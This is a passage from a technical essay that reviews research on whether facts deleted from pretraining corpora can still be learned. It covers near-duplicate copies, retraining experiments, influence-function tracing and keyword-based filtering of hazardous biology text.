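Preserving the meaning helped only a little. Copies with ten random replacements were slightly more effective than copies with 15 sensible ones. Paraphrases were less effective still, with ρ between 0.13 and 0.34 depending on which language model wrote them, and the most effective ones kept the most wording from the original. Shilov and colleagues conclude that models memorise mainly by wording, although meaning may play a small part. Imperial College London's own summary, *AI models may retain and expose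 sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), is therefore misleading where it suggests that reworded text can count nearly as much as exact copies, which is true of light edits but not of the paraphrases in the experiment.

Paraphrases may still matter in a search for withheld facts, because the experiment measured how familiar a model was with the original wording. After training on "Einstein passed away in Princeton", a model may be only slightly better at predicting "Albert Einstein died in Princeton" word for word, but able to answer where he died.

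Near-duplicates are also common in real corpora. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token corpus whose developers had already removed near-identical documents. They picked 100 passages that each occurred about 1,000 times and scanned 5% of the corpus for altered versions. Scaled to the full corpus, the results imply about 4,000 further versions of each passage within 14 edits, and more than 20,000 within 50.

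Many developers also delete repeated runs of 50 tokens. Shilov and colleagues estimate that this would still leave about 2,500 versions of each passage within 20 edits. At that distance, each version counts for more than 0.3 of an exact copy. These figures apply to heavily repeated passages, and a rare statement would have far fewer variants. Some variants also state different facts. For example, Wikipedia's articles on small French communes use nearly the same text with different names and details.

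The models in these experiments had at most 2.7 billion parameters, and meaning may matter more in larger ones. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared the *gradients* for documents and their translations. A text's gradient is the direction in which training on it would adjust the model's parameters. In more capable models, the gradients for an English document and its translation were consistently more alike than those for two unrelated English documents, but in weaker models they often were not.

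If a capable model treats a translation more like a repeat of the original, a translated copy that a string search misses could matter more in a large model than in the small ones used for retraining. This is still a prediction, because Kazdan and colleagues measured gradients rather than what the models could later recall.

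## Experiments that delete facts and retrain

To test whether a model has learned a fact and not just its wording, researchers delete text based on the people and places it names, retrain the model, and ask it about the deleted facts. A right answer may still come from a copy the deletion missed or from related facts left in the corpus. It may also be a guess based on an *answer prior*, meaning which answers the model treats as likely for that kind of question. For example, a model with no other information about Einstein might guess from his German-sounding name that he died in Berlin.

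### Removing 500 facts from a Persian corpus

Oji and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that learns a fact in English can also use it in Persian. A correct answer in Persian is weak evidence of this if the Persian training text also contained the fact, so they removed a set of facts from that text. Their experiment therefore also tests how well deletion works.

Their dataset, SIFT (Stratified Intervention Facts for Transfer), has 500 triples, 25 for each of 20 relations such as place of death and capital city. A language model proposed the triples, and a native Persian speaker checked them against Wikidata and Wikipedia. The subject is known worldwide in 386 triples and comes from the Persian-speaking world in the other 114. The team chose subjects common enough in Persian web text for their removal to matter, but not so common that it would distort the corpus.

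They started with a 572-million-parameter model trained on 187 billion tokens of English. They then continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, mixed with some of the earlier English data so that the model wouldn't forget what it knew. They did this five times, with a different version of the Persian text each time:

- the full text
- the text without any sentence that names both the subject and the object of a triple, which removed 0.6% of the tokens
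- the text without any sentence that names a subject, which removed 8.5%
- the text with every sentence that names a subject replaced by a neutral one, which keeps the name but gives no relevant facts
- the text without a random selection of sentences, none of which names a subject or object, which removed 7.8%

For each fact, the team put five candidate answers into Persian sentences equivalent to "Albert Einstein passed away in Princeton". The model's answer was the candidate whose sentences it rated most probable, averaged over five phrasings and adjusted for length. The team used two sets of wrong answers, one hard and one random.

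| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian, hard wrong answers | Random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (the English model) | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| Full | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Random sentences removed | 47.2% | 61.4% |
| Sentences naming subject and object removed | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| Sentences naming the subject removed | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| Sentences naming the subject replaced | 28.0% | 35.2% |

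The English model scored 26.0% without any deliberate training on Persian, compared with 20% for random guessing, and Oji and colleagues use that score as the baseline. Training on the full Persian text raised accuracy by 20.6 points over this baseline. Deleting every sentence that named both the subject and the object of a fact removed only 6.6 of those points. Removing random sentences made almost no difference, so the losses from the other deletions come from which text the team removed rather than how much.

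### How hard wrong answers expose guessing

The random wrong answers come from other triples with the same relation. If the question is where an Iranian poet died, they might include Paris and Vienna. A model can then pick the Iranian city because the poet's name sounds Persian, without knowing anything else about the poet. The hard wrong answers for an Iranian are other major Iranian cities, so the name is not enough to pick the right one.

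The difference is large enough to reverse one of the findings. Oji and colleagues took the model trained without any Persian sentence about the subjects, and looked at the facts that it got right in English. With random wrong answers, it also got 55.2% of the Persian-related facts right in Persian, compared with 48.7% of the general ones. It seemed to carry Persian-related facts across languages especially well. With hard wrong answers, the figures were 25.0% and 41.5%. (The 25.0% is only 6 facts out of 24, because the model knew few of the Persian-related facts in English.)

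Hard wrong answers help detect guesses based on a name, but they are much less effective at detecting answers inferred from related facts. If the choices for Einstein's place of death are Princeton, Berlin, Munich, Zurich and Bern, the sound of his name doesn't help much, but a model that knows where he worked in old age can still choose correctly.

### Does deleting sentences leave evidence behind?

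After Oji and colleagues deleted the sentences that named both the subject and the object, the model could still have learned a fact from the remaining Persian text or carried it over from English. To exclude facts carried over from English, they looked only at those the model got wrong in English, and it got 30.1% of these right in Persian. When they deleted every sentence that named the subject, this fell to 24.4%, about the same as the English model's 24.1%. They conclude that deleting only the sentences with both names leaves usable evidence in the corpus, probably in documents that name the subject in one sentence and the object in another.

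The conclusion is plausible, but these two percentages are weak support for it. They correspond to 71 of 236 facts and 59 of 242, and a gap of a dozen facts could easily be chance. The comparison with random deletion is more persuasive. On the facts it got wrong in English, the model trained with random sentences deleted also scored 30.1% in Persian. For these facts, deleting every sentence with both names did no more harm than deleting unrelated text, so most of what the model relied on must have been outside those sentences.

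The overall drop from 40.0% to 32.4% is bigger, at 38 facts, but it has another possible cause. The model answered about 26 of those 38 correctly in English. Deleting every Persian sentence about Einstein removes evidence about his death, but also the text from which the model could learn that the Persian and English spellings of his name refer to the same person. Losing that link may explain part of the drop.

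The version with neutral sentences partly tests this, because it keeps the Persian name in the corpus. Accuracy fell further, to 28.0%, so seeing the name isn't enough by itself. But a neutral sentence may not help the model work out who the person is. Oji and colleagues also suspect that repeating similar sentences so often was itself harmful.

Some copies may also have survived because the team cut sentences longer than 300 characters into pieces before matching names. If one piece named Einstein and the next named Princeton, neither would count as a co-occurrence, and the whole sentence would presumably stay in the corpus.

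Deleting by subject is safer but removes about 14 times as much text. It removed 5.1 billion tokens for 437 subjects, an average of almost 12 million each.

### How much carries over from English

The model trained without any Persian sentence about the subjects also shows how much knowledge transfers between languages. It got 39.9% right in Persian among the facts it knew in English, and 24.4% among those it didn't. For the English model, which can hardly read Persian, the two figures were 27.5% and 24.1%. So some knowledge carries over from English to Persian, but most doesn't.

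How much carries over depends on how often the English text mentions the subject. For subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions, the model did little better than the floor, even on facts it knew in English. For subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions, it got 46% to 51% of the facts it knew in English right in Persian. This explains most of the difference between the two groups of facts, since the typical general subject had 196,000 English mentions and the typical Persian-related one had 284. But even for subjects with 1 million to 10 million mentions, the model trained on the full Persian text did much better, getting 82% right compared with 51%.

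*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) had already found that the frequency of a fact in the training text of OLMo, an open model, strongly predicts whether the model can recall it in different languages. That study measured a correlation, and famous people tend to be famous in many languages. Oji and colleagues deleted the Persian mentions, so they could separate the effect of English frequency from direct learning in Persian.

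The results may not hold for larger models or other languages. The model has 572 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Persian is also a hard case because its script shares no letters with English, so the model has to learn every name again. Facts might carry over more easily between English and languages that spell most names the same way, such as German and Spanish. Someone searching a filtered English corpus also faces the risk that a model will learn a fact from a foreign-language copy and state it in English, which this experiment didn't test.

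### Replacing documents partway through training

Oji and colleagues deleted sentences, so a fact split between two sentences could survive. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) replaced whole documents instead. They saved computation by repeating only a short stretch of training. They could do this because the developers of OLMo 2 publish checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training) and the training data in its original order.

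They chose facts that the model got wrong at every earlier checkpoint, first got right at a particular one, and kept getting right for some time afterwards. They then went back to the checkpoint before that one, replaced some of the documents the model had seen between the two, and retrained it on the altered batch. They did this at two points in training for each of two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and repeated every run five times.

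One version replaced every document in the batch that contained both the subject and the object (0.5% to 4.7% of the documents). The other replaced every document that contained either one (17.3% to 43.7%).

A *majority baseline*, which always gives the most common answer for each relation, measured what simple guessing could achieve. If the relation is native language and the most common answer is French, the baseline's answer is French for everybody. Replacing the documents containing both names lowered accuracy, but it was still 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above this baseline. Replacing the documents containing either name stopped the models from learning the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case.

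The first result is striking because the models got all of these facts wrong at the start of the batch, then learned many of them even though no document in the batch contained both names. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that the models may have drawn on earlier batches, on chains of facts across several documents, or on other pairs of names that the models represent similarly. They didn't test these explanations.

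Earlier batches are unlikely to be the whole explanation. If they had been enough, the models would still have learned the facts when the team replaced every document that contained either name, so documents with only one of the names must have contributed something. But the second version also removed every mention of the correct answers from the batch. A model that hasn't been trained on the word "Princeton" for hundreds of steps may rate it as an unlikely answer to any question. Part of the drop could come from this rather than from losing evidence about the particular fact.

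The team also ran the experiment in reverse. For facts that the model had originally learned in the next batch, they moved that batch's documents with both names into the current one. Accuracy rose well above the baseline, but not to 100%. So documents with both names help a model learn a fact, but they are neither necessary nor always sufficient.

Many documents that contain both names in a fact don't state the fact. A document can mention France and Paris without saying that Paris is the capital of France. Nadkarni and colleagues had GPT-5 read a sample of the documents, and only a fraction of those with both names contained enough information to answer the question. The deletion therefore removed many documents that weren't copies. It could also have missed some copies, because the team searched for the names as exact strings.

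### Comparing search methods by retraining

Nadkarni and colleagues also tested multiple-choice questions that don't reduce to a pair of names, such as school science questions. They searched with each question and its correct answer using two methods, BM25 and the early embedding-based system DPR, then replaced the 1,000 highest-ranked documents for each question and retrained. Accuracy should fall more when a method is better at finding the documents that the model learns from.

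| Test | Model size | Before | After BM25 deletion | After DPR deletion | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 1 billion | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% | 25.0% |
| SciQ | 7 billion | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% | 25.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 1 billion | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 27.6% |
| OpenBookQA | 7 billion | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% | 27.6% |
| MMLU | 1 billion | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 26.9% |
| MMLU | 7 billion | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% | 26.9% |

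BM25 did better than DPR in all six cases. GPT-5 also rated more of BM25's results as relevant than DPR's. DPR dates from 2020, and newer encoders would probably narrow the gap or reverse it.

Neither method brought accuracy down to the baseline. In exploratory runs, replacing 2,000 documents per question instead of 1,000 made very little difference. If the remaining accuracy came from copies ranked just below the top 1,000, doubling the number should have lowered it more. It seems more likely to have come from documents that these methods rank far down, from earlier batches, or from general knowledge that isn't in any particular document.

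This is a useful way to compare search methods because it measures whether they find the text that affects the model. However, all the experiments took place in the first few thousand steps of training. A finished model has been trained on far more text and can draw on many more related facts to infer the missing one, so deleting the matching documents might have even less effect on it.

### Replacing names with placeholders

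Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, kept the training documents but used a program to replace the names of people, places, organisations and other entities with placeholders. "Albert Einstein died in Princeton" would become something like "PERSON1 died in PLACE2". A name keeps the same placeholder throughout a document but can get a different one in another document, so the model can't combine facts about Einstein from different documents.

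The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the original text and one on the text with placeholders. On LAMA, a test of factual questions, a model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 34.7% correctly when trained on the original text and 3.9% when trained on the text with placeholders. All of the placeholder models, including one with 3 billion parameters, scored 4% or less. They could still find answers in text they were given. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the 1.7-billion-parameter placeholder model scored 48.5%, compared with 43.2% for its counterpart.

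Cohen and colleagues checked 50 documents and estimate that the program missed 10% to 13% of the mentions, mostly rare names. It also left descriptions in place, such as "the 44th President of the world's most powerful country" for Barack Obama.

The test can't quite show this, because the researchers also put placeholders in the questions. Without a passage to read, nobody could say where PERSON1 died, however much they knew about Einstein. The test format therefore probably causes some of the drop. Cohen and colleagues report that their main trends held when they varied the use of placeholders at test time, which makes it less likely that the format explains the whole drop.

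Hiding names also removes much more than most developers would want, because it takes out nearly all facts about particular people and places to remove any one such fact. It suits a model that will always have documents to consult, which is the kind Cohen and colleagues have in mind.

### Right answers with no matching sentence

A deletion experiment creates facts with no matching sentences, but every corpus already has some. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested them on BEAR, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts. For each fact, they counted the sentences in the training text that contained both entities, allowing for aliases and differences in capitalization. They then fitted a curve for the probability that a model answers correctly after x such sentences:

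F(x) = 1 − [L₀ + x₀ ÷ (1 + x)^α]

Here L₀ is the error rate that would remain even with unlimited sentences, x₀ sets the starting point, and α measures how fast a particular model learns. The best fit had L₀ = 0 and x₀ = 0.88. With no matching sentences, the curve gives

F(0) = 1 − 0.88 = 0.12

so the models should get about 12% of these questions right. For the model that learned fastest, with α = 0.12, a single sentence raises this to 19% and ten sentences to 34%.

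The curve is only approximate. It predicts 62% for that model at 1,024 sentences, but the model's measured accuracy on facts with at least that many was 85%. The 12% might also be off by several points. The same calculation gives 8% on a larger version of the test.

Even so, it is more than random guessing would achieve. BEAR questions have between 5 and 60 possible answers, averaging about 32, and a random choice among 32 is right 3% of the time. Christoph and colleagues suggest that the deletion may have missed some sentences, that related facts may have helped, and that the model may have made educated guesses.

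Deleting the matching sentences can also have little effect on this test. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) deleted them for facts with at least ten matches, and accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points on one corpus and 3.2 on another.

### Missed copies, guesses or related facts

Answer priors explain some of these results but not all. They probably account for much of the 12% in the BEAR test and for most of the ten-point gap between random and hard wrong answers in the Persian experiment. They can't easily explain how the OLMo 2 models stayed at least 30 points above the majority baseline. Guessing from clues in the subject's name could beat that baseline, but probably not by so much across a dozen relations.

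It's harder to choose between missed copies and related facts. Suppose that a corpus contains these two documents:

- Einstein joined the Institute for Advanced Study in 1933 and stayed there for the rest of his life.
- The Institute for Advanced Study is in Princeton.

Neither of the two passages about the Institute names both Einstein and Princeton, so a co-occurrence deletion leaves both in the corpus. Together they make Princeton the obvious guess for where he died. Suppose the corpus also contains a memoir saying that the father of relativity died in Princeton. This missed copy of the fact survives for the same reason. Someone who sees only the retrained model's correct answer can't tell whether it came from the memoir or from the two passages.

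Deleting every document that names Einstein doesn't fully separate the explanations either. It removes the first document about the Institute, which breaks the chain, but it also removes any copy of the fact that names Einstein and calls Princeton something else, such as "the New Jersey university town". If accuracy then falls, either removal could be the cause.

A model may not even need to reason from one document to the other. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) argues that models easily learn which words often appear together and use this instead of the fact. A model that associates Einstein with the Institute, and the Institute with Princeton, might favour Princeton for almost any question about a place in Einstein's life. It would then get his place of death right and his place of birth wrong. Asking about several relations for the same subject could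 reveal this.

A more direct experiment would have a language model read the documents that name the subject but not the object, and delete only those that state the fact in some other way. If the retrained model still answered correctly, related facts or an answer prior would be the better explanation. If it no longer did, the earlier deletion had missed copies. Reading every document in a training batch would take too much computation, as Nadkarni and colleagues point out, but the number of documents should be manageable for a few subjects that aren't very famous.

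### Facts that no document states

In the Institute example, a reader needs only two documents, but some facts can be recovered only from many documents that each reveal very little.

Suppose a city appears in a corpus only under a code number. One document gives its distance from London as 340 km, which places it on a circle around London. Another gives its distance from Berlin as 880 km. The two circles cross at two points, one in northern France and one in the North Sea. A third document gives its distance from Rome as 1,110 km, which rules out the point in the North Sea, so the city is Paris.

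Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested whether models can infer a fact that their training data only implies in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They fine-tuned models on the distances between a code-named city and known cities. They asked which city it was without showing the models the distances again or letting them write out their reasoning. The models could identify the city as Paris and use this to answer other questions about it. In other experiments, models trained on the results of individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased, and models trained on a function's inputs and outputs could write its definition.

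The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated patterns. Those experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models can infer. The training was also unusually favourable because it presented many statements about the same hidden city in a short time, whereas a pretraining corpus would scatter a few of them among trillions of tokens of other text.

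If a model did infer a withheld fact this way, a search for copies would correctly find none. Deleting any single document and retraining would probably make no difference, because the remaining distances would still identify the city. To withhold the city's identity, a developer would have to recognise that the distances reveal it and delete most of them, even though each one looks harmless.

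## Tracing a model's answer back to its training text

Tracing starts from the model's answer and looks for the training text that led to it, whereas the searches described so far start from a fact and look for passages that state it. If a model answers that Einstein died in Princeton, tracing might lead to a memoir that calls him "the father of relativity", even if nobody thought to search for that phrase. Some tracing tools compare the words of the answer with the corpus. Others use the model's parameters to estimate how much each passage contributed to the answer.

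### Matching the words of the answer

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which develops the Olmo models, runs OLMoTrace, a tool that highlights the parts of a model's answer that appear word for word in the model's training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report in *OLMoTrace* that the tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens, including data from the later training stages, in about 4.5 seconds per answer.

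The answers in their speed test averaged 458 tokens. An answer that long contains about 105,000 different runs of tokens, and looking up every one would be slow. But infini-gram's suffix array is in alphabetical order, so one lookup per starting position is enough. Suppose the corpus is again "Einstein lived in Princeton and died in Princeton", and the model's answer is "died in Princeton in 1955". The computer finds where the whole answer would go in the sorted list of suffixes, which is between "died in Princeton" and "Einstein lived in Princeton and died in Princeton". The suffix with the longest matching beginning has to be one of these two neighbours. Here it is the first, so "died in Princeton" is the longest run from this starting position that the corpus contains. The computer repeats this from every position in the answer and drops any run that lies inside a longer one.

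The tool then shows only the most distinctive runs. It multiplies the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. For each run, it fetches up to ten documents, chosen at random if there are more, and sorts them with BM25. These limits keep the display readable, but a run as short as "died in Princeton" could easily be left out of the results for a long answer.

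OLMoTrace can work well for a plainly worded fact. When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found the same words in the training data and linked to an original web page. It did much worse when Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, asked Olmo 3 for a short biography of himself (*Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison, 2025). None of the documents OLMoTrace highlighted had anything to do with him. For example, it matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" with a document about somebody else.

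A training document that shares a run of words with an answer is not necessarily the answer's source, and Liu and colleagues warn users not to assume it is. Stock phrases occur in many documents, and the model could have learned them from any of these. For example, "died in Princeton" might match a page about another physicist, even if the model learned where Einstein died from a Russian memoir that shares no words with the answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on an OLMo 2 model's answers to moral questions and found 86% of the matching tokens in the reasoning before the decision and about 1% in the decision itself. The decisions were presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which would partly explain the difference.

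Changing names also breaks up the matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could find the source of code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on 7-token snippets, which rarely contained a renamed variable, but fell far behind a competing method on snippets longer than 15 tokens. A biography that replaces "Einstein" with "the physicist" would interrupt a match in the same way.

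### How influence functions work

An *influence function* estimates how a model's answer would change if one passage had been missing from its training data. The passage and the answer don't need to share any words.

The calculation compares gradients, the directions in which training on a text would adjust the model's parameters. If a passage's gradient points in much the same direction as the gradient of "Einstein died in Princeton", training on the passage also makes that sentence more likely. If the gradients are at right angles, training on the passage doesn't change the sentence's likelihood, and if they point in opposite directions, it makes the sentence less likely.

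The calculation also has to allow for the rest of the training text. Some changes to the parameters would make the model much worse at predicting that text, so a single passage can't move the model far in those directions. The *curvature* of the loss measures this resistance. Dividing by it gives more weight to directions in which the model can move easily:

influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

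Here z is the training passage, q is the query (the answer being traced), and L is the loss. ∇L(q) and ∇L(z) are the gradients of the loss on the query and the passage, and H, the *Hessian*, is a table of the loss's curvature for every pair of parameters. The influence divided by n, the number of passages in the training data, estimates how much the loss on the query would rise if z were removed and the model retrained. A positive score means the passage helped to produce the answer.

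In a model with only two parameters, a query might have the gradient (1, 1), passage A (3, 0) and passage B (0, 1). Without the curvature, A scores 3 and B scores 1. If the curvature is 10 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, A's score becomes 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3 while B's is still 1, so B has more influence even though its gradient is shorter.

The formula assumes that training ended at the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, which isn't true of large language models. The usual corrections change what the score means. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) interprets the score as a measure of how strongly the trained model would respond to giving a passage more weight, rather than as a prediction of what retraining without that passage would do.

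Even an exact calculation would give low scores to the copies of a repeated fact, because it removes only one passage at a time.

Exact calculation is also impossible at this scale. Even for a small model with 356 million parameters, the Hessian would have about 10¹⁷ entries, so researchers use approximations. GradSim ignores curvature and compares the gradients directly, TrackStar estimates the curvature from compressed gradients, and K-FAC approximates it separately for each layer.

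### A test on facts with known evidence

Researchers need facts whose source text they already know to check whether influence functions find the right text. Sindlinger and colleagues created such facts by deleting sentences and retraining. They used two models with 355.8 million parameters each, one trained on 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text from Common Corpus and the other on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They counted a fact as known if the model ranked the right answer first in all three phrasings of a multiple-choice question, which would almost never happen by random guessing.

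For each fact that a model knew, they deleted every sentence that named both entities. Nadkarni and colleagues had found that this alone doesn't stop a model from learning a fact, so the team also deleted sentences with only one of the names, unless that name occurred in 30,000 sentences or more. They then trained new models on the remaining text. These are the results for facts whose two names had originally occurred together in at least ten sentences:

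| Training text | Facts tested | Known before deletion | Still known | Lost | Newly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | 601 | 113 (18.8%) | 61 | 52 | 30 |
| Wikipedia | 3,221 | 659 (20.5%) | 398 | 261 | 158 |

After the deletion, the models got 46% and 40% of the facts they had previously answered correctly wrong, but overall accuracy fell by only 3.7 and 3.2 percentage points because new right answers made up for much of the loss. Some of these new answers came from removing wrong options. With most mentions of Warsaw gone, for example, a model may stop choosing it as the capital of the Czech Republic and choose Prague. Others may be due to chance, because the team trained each model only once and shuffled the text differently each time. Chance could also explain some of the losses, so the number of facts that depended on the deleted sentences may be lower than 52 and 261.

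More than half of the known facts survived the deletion, and incomplete name matching is one possible reason. The team collected aliases from Wikidata and the test, along with words like "Polish" for things from Poland. They warn that entities can be referred to in so many ways that the matching may still have missed some. It would also miss a sentence that refers to a person only as "he". The model could just as well have guessed the answers from answer priors, or inferred them from sentences about very common entities, which the deletion left in place.

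Sindlinger and colleagues then applied influence functions to the facts the models had lost. For each fact, they ranked all the sentences they had deleted for it along with a sample of five million sentences. With K-FAC, only 19% of the ten most influential sentences for the Wikipedia facts named both entities, while 66% named just one. They also tried subtracting each sentence's influence on a wrong answer from its influence on the right one. Even then, no method found both names in more than 26% of the top ten for Wikipedia or 35% for Common Corpus.

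Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which made up 22% of the top ten, are clearly an artefact. The team attributes this to a step that scales all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text too much weight. But other sentences with one name may really have helped, by teaching the model that Buenos Aires is a likely answer to questions about places. We can't tell from the retraining whether they did, because for less common names it removed both kinds of sentence.

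### Stating a fact and affecting the model

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced TrackStar and compared it with ordinary search on a much larger scale. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a corpus of 160 billion tokens, and searched all 365 million passages in the corpus for text related to 5,415 facts.

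The researchers measured whether each method found passages that state the fact, as judged by another language model, and whether the passages it found affected the model. For the second measure, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer, averaged over the top ten passages. In the table, a method scores 1 for a fact if the first passage that states it ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on.

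| Method | Average of 1 ÷ rank | Fact stated in the top ten | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko, an embedding search | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding statements of a fact, although it uses no information about the model, but the passages TrackStar found had more effect on the model. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, training on TrackStar's choices raised the probability of the right answer by 0.90%, compared with 0.52% for the sentences that the test's dataset lists as stating the fact. However, a program compiled that list, and some of its entries are wrong.

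I think the measure of effect favours TrackStar. TrackStar picks passages whose gradients align with the query's, and a training step moves the model along the passage's gradient, so its passages should do well almost by design. The test also measures what would change the model now, which may differ from what taught it the fact. As Chang and colleagues point out, a fact the model learned early may leave only a small gradient at the end of training.

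BM25 has an advantage because the questions and the passages usually spell names the same way. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier fact-tracing tests for rewarding shared words, and they include paraphrased text in their own to reduce this. No method was best across all of their tasks. A comparison limited to aliases and translations would be more relevant to withheld facts, and BM25 would probably do much worse on it.

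The passages that TrackStar ranks highly can still help explain an answer. The model correctly said that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the most influential passage was about a different Alemayehu, which suggests that the model guessed an Ethiopian city from an Ethiopian name. For a question about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam, from which a model could infer Dutch. Other results were noise. The top passage for Cadillac's origin in Detroit advertised a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia.

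Chang and colleagues also found that influential passages were more likely to state the fact when the model was larger or had trained longer. Tracing may therefore work better on current models than on the small ones Sindlinger and colleagues used.

### Unexpected wording and incomplete coverage

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence that tracing can find copies nobody anticipated, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They asked two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual questions each, and ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers. They then used a larger language model and a keyword search to look for the correct answer in the top-ranked documents, and checked the hits by hand.

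The answer appeared somewhere in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the 7-billion-parameter model's questions and 30% of the larger model's. It was often in a language other than English, such as Spanish or Portuguese. An English string search would probably have missed those documents, but the influence function found them without a translated query.

The 55% and 30% don't measure search recall, because the 5 million documents contain only 2.5 billion tokens and may not have included the answer to an obscure question. Ruis and colleagues think the larger model's figure is lower because its questions were more obscure, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened. The researchers also chose questions so that each model got half of them wrong, and documents with the right answer may have had little influence on a wrong answer.

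The experiment by Dai and colleagues supports the same conclusion for grammar. They trained models with 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and wrote rules to identify sentences that directly show each of 15 grammatical patterns. They set those sentences aside, ranked the others by influence, deleted the top 60,000 and retrained. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than it did after deleting similar sentences at random. It also fell more than it did after deleting sentences chosen by BM25. Influence functions had found useful text that the hand-written rules missed. However, a withheld fact may have only a few copies in the corpus, whereas tens of thousands of sentences can help a model learn a grammatical pattern.

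The main practical obstacle is covering the whole pretraining corpus. Ruis and colleagues note that ranking all of it for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining the model. Chang and colleagues avoided repeating this computation for each question by storing a compressed gradient for every passage, but for C4 these gradients took up 87 terabytes. At that rate, Olmo 3's pretraining corpus would need about 3,200 terabytes, more than 100 times the size of the text.

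Researchers therefore still use samples. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study of Olmo 3 that scored about 5.68 million of 1.26 billion documents. This was enough for the study's aim of comparing broad categories of text. But if 40 of the 1.26 billion documents said where Einstein died, a random sample of that size would have only about a 17% chance of including any of them.

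### Adding tracing to a text search

Tracing is most useful for finding new search terms. A searcher can calculate each passage's influence on the sentence "Albert Einstein died in Princeton", even if the model never produces it, and have a judge read the few hundred most influential passages. If one calls Einstein "the father of relativity", a string search for that phrase can cover the entire corpus in milliseconds. To save computation, the searcher could calculate influence only for documents that mention Princeton, although this would miss copies that call the town something else.

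Tracing can't show that no copy remains, even when it covers every passage. BM25 found a statement of the fact in C4 for 84.5% of the questions, while TrackStar's top ten contained one for only 51.5%. Allowing for some errors by the judge, TrackStar must have missed statements of about a third of the facts. An influence ranking also produces a top ten whether or not the corpus contains a copy.

The choice of tracing method can affect the conclusion. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. For example, a developer who wanted to claim that a model worked out a withheld fact could report only the method that found no copy.

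## What deliberately filtered models still know

In the retraining experiments, researchers began with a list of facts and deleted the text that matched it. A developer who wants to keep a whole subject such as medicine out of a model can't list every fact in it. The developer has to build a filter that recognises the subject, train the model on the text that passes, and then test what the model knows.

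Several large AI companies have mentioned filtering their pretraining corpora in this way. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these statements in 2025 and found that none gave precise details of what the company had removed, how, or how well it had worked. They built their own filter to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon, and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining text. They measured what the models still knew with WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology.

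### A filter that passes most documents unread

O'Brien and colleagues had a language model list technical terms from about 15,000 research papers on the unwanted subject, skipping words that are common in ordinary writing. A second pass removed irrelevant terms, leaving 6,178. A program then searched all 410 million pretraining documents for these terms. About 375 million documents (91.58%) contained fewer than two and went into the training text with no further check.

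The strictest version of the filter dropped every document that the keyword list flagged. In other versions, a classifier checked the flagged documents and restored those that looked harmless. On the smaller midtraining corpus, this reduced the share of dropped documents from 9.36% to 4.96%. The classifier never checked documents that the keyword list had passed, so it could not catch anything the list had missed.

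Like a rule that deletes only documents naming both Einstein and Princeton, this filter misses text that uses other words for the same things.

Short texts can pass even if they use the usual vocabulary. Suppose that people writing about a subject use a listed term once every 200 words on average, at random. A 3,000-word article would contain about 15 of them, and the filter would almost certainly catch it. A 100-word forum reply would contain 0.5 on average, and the chance that it has fewer than two is

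e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.91

so nine out of ten such replies would pass. The 200 is invented, but a plain-language explanation probably uses far fewer listed terms than the research papers that the list came from. Text in other languages is another gap. The classifier had learned only from English, and the list presumably contained few foreign words.

### What the 98% catch rate measures

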